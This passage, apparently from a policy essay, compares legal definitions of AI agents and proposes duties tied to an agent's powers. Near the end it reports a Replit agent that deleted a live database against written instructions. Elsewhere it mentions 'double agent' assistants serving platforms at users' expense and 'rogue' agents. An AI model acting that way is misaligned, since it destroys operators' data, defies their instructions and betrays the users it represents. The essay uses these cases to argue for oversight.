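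China has the broadest official definition of an AI agent. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued opinions on how the country should develop and govern agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the definition as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The opinions are policy rather than statute, so no company has yet had to argue in court about whether its product meets the definition.

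The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft from US Senator Warner's office, is a narrower proposal concerning agents that deal with large online platforms for consumers. The draft calls such an agent a "CUA" and, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), defines it as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform on their behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

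The three definitions give these results for the five test systems:

| Test system | SB 1106, July text | China's opinions | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer | No | No | No |
| Hiring agent | Yes, if it plans its own steps | Yes | Probably not, because it works for an employer |
| Benefits rule engine | No | No | No |
| Trading agent | Unclear, because it waits for a click | Probably | No |
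| General office agent | Yes | Yes | Only when it deals with a large platform for its user |

The hiring agent could fall outside the California definition if its maker fixed the order of searching, writing, booking and closing in advance, because it would then not break the goal into tasks "independently". Applicants would notice no difference. The trading agent is unclear because the bill refers to what a system "can" do. If changing a setting would let the product trade alone, it arguably qualifies even while a trader approves each order. China's opinions provide for decisions that need the user's authorisation, which suggests that a system can still be an agent if it needs the user's approval for some decisions.

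A more serious problem with Warner's definition is that it includes the good conduct the law is meant to secure, so an agent that concealed its actions or exceeded its scope would arguably not be a CUA. The definition that Osmond and Jego assembled from the technical documents of six AI developers has a similar problem. It describes agentic AI as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", which the Replit agent did not do. A definition should describe what a system can do and leave requirements for good behaviour to the legal duties.

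Whether these definitions are precise enough depends on how the law uses them. California's SB 1106 would mainly have added agentic AI to the state's inventory and to a risk analysis of critical infrastructure. If an agency wrongly listed a file-sorting script, the mistake would waste a few minutes of an official's time. The same wording would be too vague to decide whether a company owed a fine or needed a licence. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which normally ends a bill's chances for the session. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had said the bill would be the first US federal or state law to define agentic AI.

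### The case for laws that don't mention agents

Opponents of a separate category argue that technology-neutral law stays current longer. The June version of SB 1106 supports their argument, because its definition covered only stochastic systems and could have become outdated as soon as developers combined language models with other methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection takes the more moderate view that a definition lasts longer if it describes what a system does rather than the technology behind it. The committee wants umbrella terms to be broad from the start because other statutes borrow them. California's definition of AI, for example, appeared in 13 code sections within 18 months of taking effect.

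The opponents' second argument is that existing law already applies to agents through the work they do. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine groups and identify the EU laws each group triggers. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds falls under the AI Act's transparency rules and the GDPR. A coding agent can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into digital products, and an accounting agent can trigger financial law if it gives investment advice. Most of these agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so classifying them by design would do little to identify their risks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

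Liability law can also adapt without a new category. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the news site Forkast. A court can apply that rule without deciding whether the system is an agent.

These arguments show that existing laws already apply to agents. They are less convincing about oversight, because much of this law applies only after something has gone wrong, and each authority sees only the problems within its own remit. A data protection regulator may learn of the leaked salaries but not of the wrong payment that the same agent made an hour later. None of the authorities enforcing these laws needs to know how many agents a company runs.

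### What naming agents has produced so far

Singapore named agents first. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts:

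- assessing and limiting the risks in advance;
- making people meaningfully accountable;
- adding technical controls and processes;
- enabling users to take responsibility.

Singapore's framework describes agentic AI as agents that can independently plan, reason and act to achieve objectives for users. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether built in-house or bought. The loose definition does no harm here, because a company that misreads it misses some advice but still has all its legal duties.

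US standards work is also proceeding without a binding definition. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, sets out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, and planned listening sessions on what keeps particular sectors from adopting agents. The work on identity may matter most for oversight. A bank that receives a loan application from software needs to know whom the software represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

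Congress may ask NIST to do more work on AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September on a proposal by House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, which followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. NIST would write standards for "discovering, verifying, and controlling AI agents", including guidance on how organisations can find and track them, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Congressman Gottheimer's office. A separate term for agents is useful here, because staff can't search a network for them without some idea of what to look for. The term doesn't have to be exact, since a search that also turns up a few ordinary scripts is still useful.

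California's proposed inventory would have had a similar benefit, because the state would have listed the general office agent before anyone used it for a high-risk decision.

China's policy opinions on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, go further. They call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may take alone. They also say users should keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it, and propose registration platforms that would record an agent's identity, developer and declared capabilities.

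Even in China, the heavier burdens depend on the sector in which an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. Being classed as an agent brings a product into the framework, but its sector then determines most of how it is regulated, much as a listed use does under the EU AI Act. The landlord's office agent would probably get the lighter treatment, because its maker sells it for office work.

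Naming AI agents doesn't guarantee closer oversight of them, either. In April 2026, US bank supervisors named agentic AI to exclude it from their guidance on models.

### Agents that represent someone

The AI AGENT Act offers a better reason for a separate category. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls the bill, S. 5051, one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents. It would require large platforms to let users delegate their access to a registered agent. In return, the agent would owe its user duties like a trustee's, which the user could not waive. Tech Policy Press explains that the bill is aimed partly at "double agents", assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense. For example, Amazon would have to ensure that its assistant Alexa acted in the interests of the shopper using it.

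A duty of loyalty makes sense only for something that acts on another's behalf. *Governing AI Agents*, an article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, compares AI agents with human agents, using the law and economics developed for the latter. A person who hires an estate agent gives up some discretion, knows less than the agent does and can't be sure whose interests the agent puts first. Users of AI agents have the same problems, and Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions that are hard to interpret.

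This argument supports a category narrower than "AI agents", because it depends on whom the agent represents. The hiring agent represents the employer and owes the applicants no loyalty, while an applicant's own agent, which writes letters and books interviews, would owe loyalty to the applicant even if it ran on the same model.

The bill's registry would work largely by controlling agents' access to platforms. According to a summary of the draft from Senator Warner's office (2026), a platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, had repeatedly engaged in fraud or malicious activity, or had lost the user's consent. The Federal Trade Commission would set rules for removing providers that breached their duties. Controlling access partly makes up for the weak definition, since an agent that fell outside it would have no right to access platforms. It wouldn't stop an agent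 that used the customer's own password in an ordinary browser, unless the platform noticed.

Some proposals would give agents their own legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two models of accountability from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other makes the agent a legal person with assets a court could seize. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes hypothetical agents that buy market data under a contract and sue if the seller doesn't deliver. In July, PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reported that Delaware was proposing a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents.

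A California law of 30 September excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under the state's public records and open meetings acts (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026).

A separate category for AI agents doesn't require legal personhood, and holding a human responsible for what an agent does is much easier to administer. One instruction can start 50 copies of an agent that run for an afternoon and then disappear. If each copy were a legal person, someone would have to decide which of them held the assets. This problem doesn't arise when the person who started the copies is responsible for all of them, however many there are.

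### Duties attached to a power

Legislators could also base duties on what software can do, regardless of what it is called. ESMA's test for algorithmic trading is close to this, since it depends on what the software sets in an order. A general version might apply to any software whose account can pay out more than €500 a day, or alter or delete more than 100 existing records a day. The operator would have to enforce limits outside the software, keep a log that the software can't edit and have a way to stop the software. The thresholds are daily totals because, as with trading limits, an agent could otherwise split a large payment into small ones.

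An administrator can look up an account's permissions, which makes this test easier to apply than a level of autonomy. Adding an empty approval wouldn't help a company avoid it either, as long as the account kept the power. The five test systems would come out differently from any definition of an agent:

- **The résumé scorer** is outside if it only adds a score to each file.
- **The hiring agent** is inside if it can close more than 100 files a day.
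- **The benefits rule engine** is inside if it can change the status of that many claims, although no definition of an agent includes it.
- **The trading agent** depends on whether its own account can send an order or only the trader's can.
- **The general office agent** is outside with permission only to read files, and inside once it can delete them in bulk.

The main drawback of a test based on money and records is that it would also cover payroll programs and nightly database clean-ups, which have the same powers. The duties would therefore have to be ones that a well-run company already meets. The test would also miss the leaked salaries, because the office agent paid nobody and deleted nothing. To cover that case, the drafter would have to add the power to read confidential files and send material outside the organisation. The test would still miss some harms, such as those caused by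 an agent that gives a tenant wrong advice about a deposit.

The two approaches would also give a regulator different information. A register of agents could show how many a company runs, who is responsible for each and which language model it uses, so the regulator would know whom to warn if researchers found a flaw in that model. The register would not show what an agent could do unless the operator also had to record its permissions. Duties attached to a power, such as moving money or destroying records, would identify the software that has that power and leave a log to examine afterwards, but they would not show whether 200 companies depended on the same model.

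A broad definition is therefore good enough for a register, where misclassifying a system does little harm, but limits and logging requirements are better based on what a system is able to do. In Lemkin's case, a register entry would have identified the agent and its operator only after the agent had deleted the database. The agent already had written instructions not to proceed and did so anyway, but it would have been stopped if its account had lacked permission to delete live data.
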